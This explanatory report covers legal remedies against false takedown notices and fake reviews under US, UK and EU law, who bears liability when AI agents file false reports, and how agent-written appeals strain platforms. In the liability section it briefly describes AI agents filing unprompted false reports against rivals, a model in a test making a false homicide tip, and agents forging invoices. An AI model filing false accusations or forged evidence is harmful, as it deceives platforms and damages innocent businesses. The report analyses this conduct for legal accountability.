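The legal duty to restore covers only material that a platform stores for its users, so Google had no duty to return the delisted T-shirt shops to its search results. Federal law has no counter-notice procedure for trademark and patent complaints, and each marketplace sets its own rules for answering them.

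Section 512(f) of the DMCA is supposed to deter false notices. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the damages, including lawyers' fees, that result when a platform relies on it. The section has had little effect on people who send false notices, mainly because the victim has to prove that the sender knew the notice was false.

An appeals court made that difficult in a case that began in 2007, when Universal Music had YouTube remove a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. The court held that before sending a notice, a copyright owner must consider whether the use is *fair use* (an exception for purposes such as comment or parody). But the owner only needs to honestly believe that it is not, and as in the Massachusetts ruling, that belief need not be reasonable. The parties settled in 2018 without a trial.

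The sums awarded are also small. In 2015 a federal court in California awarded about $25,000 against a man who had used a false notice to remove a student journalist's blog post. About $22,000 of that was for lawyers' fees, and $960 was for the journalist's own time. The defendant never appeared in court, as in several of the marketplace lawsuits. A shop with large, well-documented losses could claim far more, but it would still have to find the sender and collect the money.

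### Do fake review laws cover attacks on rivals?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule against fake reviews since October 2024. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the rule bans writing or selling reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, including AI-generated ones. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative. A business that writes fake one-star reviews of a competitor, or pays others to write them, therefore breaks the rule.

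Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. If every planted review counted as one violation, 20 of them could cost over $1 million. The automated attack worth $128 in the earlier example would lose money on average if the attacker had even a 1 in 8,000 chance of paying the maximum. The penalty is large enough to deter that attack, but an attacker may doubt that the FTC will enforce it.

The FTC's published cases give attackers some reason for that doubt. The agency sent ten warning letters in December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. It then settled with TruHeight, which sold supplements meant to make children taller. According to the National Law Review, the FTC alleged that TruHeight rewarded five-star reviews, used fake reviews by employees, and invented social media profiles that praised the company.

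In May 2026 the government sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly ran thousands of fake listings for local repair firms. According to the FTC, the company used fake five-star reviews to dilute real one-star reviews from its customers. In November, according to Newsroom America, the retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over several allegations, including that it suppressed negative reviews. Both companies were accused of improving their own image.

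Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. The act defines a fake review as one that purports to be based on a person's genuine experience but is not. Travers Smith's *Preventing fake reviews* notes that this could cover a negative review designed to undermine a competitor. British law also requires review sites to act against fakes, which gives a victim an argument against the site itself.

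The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. It opened its first five review cases under the new powers in March 2026, described in the CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews*:

- **Autotrader and Feefo:** whether one-star reviews that Feefo moderated were missing from Autotrader's site and ratings.
- **Dignity:** whether the funeral company asked staff to write positive reviews.
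- **Just Eat:** whether its system inflated the ratings of restaurants and grocers.
- **Pasta Evangelists:** whether it offered customers discounts for five-star reviews without disclosing this.

None of the five cases concerns reviews planted on a rival, and the CMA has not concluded that any of the companies broke the law. All five were still open in mid-October, according to Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, the regulator's account of its first 18 months with the new powers. The CMA had opened 20 consumer investigations by then, on subjects from parking charges to airline prices, so a café with 11 suspicious reviews should not expect the CMA to investigate its case.

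Google has undertaken to delete the reviews of people who repeatedly post fake reviews of UK businesses, positive or negative, and to ban them from posting more, wherever they live. But its penalties for businesses apply only to those that boost their own ratings. A restaurant that hires people to post one-star reviews of its neighbour risks no warning label under these terms, though the people it hires can lose their accounts.

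| Measure | Covers planted negative reviews? | Covers false reports to a platform? |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on reviews | Yes | No |
| UK ban on fake reviews | Yes | No |
| Google's undertakings in the UK | Yes for the reviewer, no for the business behind it | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Anyone can report them if they are illegal | Yes, if frequent and manifestly unfounded |

The UK Act and the US rule also leave enforcement of these bans mainly to public authorities. A victim cannot sue the attacker under the FTC rule and would have to rely on other law, such as false advertising or defamation. Self-praise, as in Singapore's cases, is easier to prosecute than an attack on a rival because it shows which business benefits.

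### Who answers for an agent's false report?

Three parties could be responsible when an AI agent files a false report. The *deployer* is the business the agent works for, the *operator* is the company that runs the agent as a service, and the *developer* is the company that built the underlying model. One company can fill all three roles.

The clearest official answer comes from Britain, where the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is responsible for what its agent does, just as it is for an employee, even if someone else designed or supplied the agent. The CMA also expects businesses to test their agents, have a person check their decisions, and fix problems quickly.

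It concerns how businesses treat customers, so it applies more clearly to a fake review that misleads shoppers than to a false complaint sent privately to Amazon. The same principle would be sensible for private complaints, because the deployer sets the goal and gains from the competitor's removal. If "the agent did it" were a defence, a dishonest owner could escape liability by asking the agent for more sales and not reading its log.

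American copyright law gives a falsely accused business less protection when an agent sends the notice, because section 512(f) requires knowledge and an owner who never saw the notice did not knowingly lie in it. In the dancing toddler case, the appeals court accepted that wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding the truth, can count as knowledge. The court also wrote favourably about software that screens for fair use in its first opinion in 2015, but it deleted that passage in 2016. It is therefore still unsettled how much an owner has to check before an agent signs thousands of notices.

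When Meta launched Muse, its personal agent for consumers, in Britain on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) stated that suppliers must explain an agent's risks and that their terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible. Meta had changed its terms after talks with the regulator. Those duties protect the person using the agent. If Muse wrongly reported a shop, the shop could not rely on a contract with the user or with Meta's agent service, because it would have none.

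Developers have so far had less to fear from the FTC. In 2024 it obtained a settlement order against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant included a tool for generating customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool's reviews contained details unrelated to what the user had typed. It later cancelled the order on its own initiative, which DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare.

Toolmakers have a good argument against being blamed for every lie a customer tells with their product, but it is weaker when the agent invents the lie. Suppose an agent carries out 10 million tasks a day and files an unprompted false report in one of every 100,000. It would file 100 false reports a day for 100 different owners, each of whom would see at most one odd mistake. Only the developer or operator could see the pattern, so at least one of them should have a duty to look for it and fix it. In the case of the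 false homicide tip, Anthropic both built the model and ran the test, so there was nobody else to share the blame.

Liability also depends on finding the agent's owner. Credentials for agents would make this easier if the platform disclosed them to a court on request.

### When both sides use agents

Agents make it easier for an innocent seller to appeal. They can collect invoices, find the relevant rule and answer in the platform's language within minutes. Sellers who used to give up would get a hearing, but so would sellers who broke the rules.

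Suppose a platform removes 1,000 listings a week, 100 of them wrongly. When appeals are tedious to write, half of the innocent sellers and one in 20 rule-breakers appeal. Once agents write the appeals, every seller appeals. The reviewer takes ten minutes per appeal and is right 95% of the time.

| Per week | Tedious appeals | Appeals by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 95 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers' time | 16 hours | 167 hours |
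| Innocent sellers restored | About 48 | 95 |
| Rule-breakers restored by mistake | About 2 | 45 |
| Appeals that succeed | 52% | 14% |

Twice as many innocent sellers get their listings back, but the platform has to do ten times as much checking and restores far more bad listings. The share of appeals that succeed also falls sharply, even though the platform's removals are as accurate as before. A platform could present that fall as proof that its decisions had improved, so published appeal success rates will become harder to interpret.

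Independent complaint bodies are already receiving more complaints. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but it had begun covering Instagram and account suspensions in between, so AI may have had little to do with the increase. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, rose 54% in 2025 to 3,490. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* attributes part of that increase to AI tools that suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help.

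European platforms cannot leave the extra appeals entirely to software, because Article 20 requires qualified staff to be involved. This protects sellers from a model that repeats its own mistake, but it means that a flood of appeals adds work for staff, who are the most expensive part of the system and also make mistakes when tired. In 2021, malicious reports filed by people overwhelmed Twitter's reviewers, who suspended journalists and researchers of extremism under a new rule on private photographs. Twitter admitted that its enforcement teams had made errors, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Admits It Messed Up In Suspending Accounts Under Its New Policy*.

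Agents could reduce the number of appeals if platforms asked accused businesses for evidence before removing anything. A platform that suspects a counterfeit could request an invoice, and the seller's agent might supply it in minutes, so checking first would delay buyers much less than it used to. An agent could also forge an invoice, so the platform would have to confirm some of them with the supplier. The deadline should still suit a person who runs a shop alone and can't respond at all hours, perhaps two days for most accusations. With a shorter deadline, an attacker could win by filing on a Saturday evening against a seller who has no agent.
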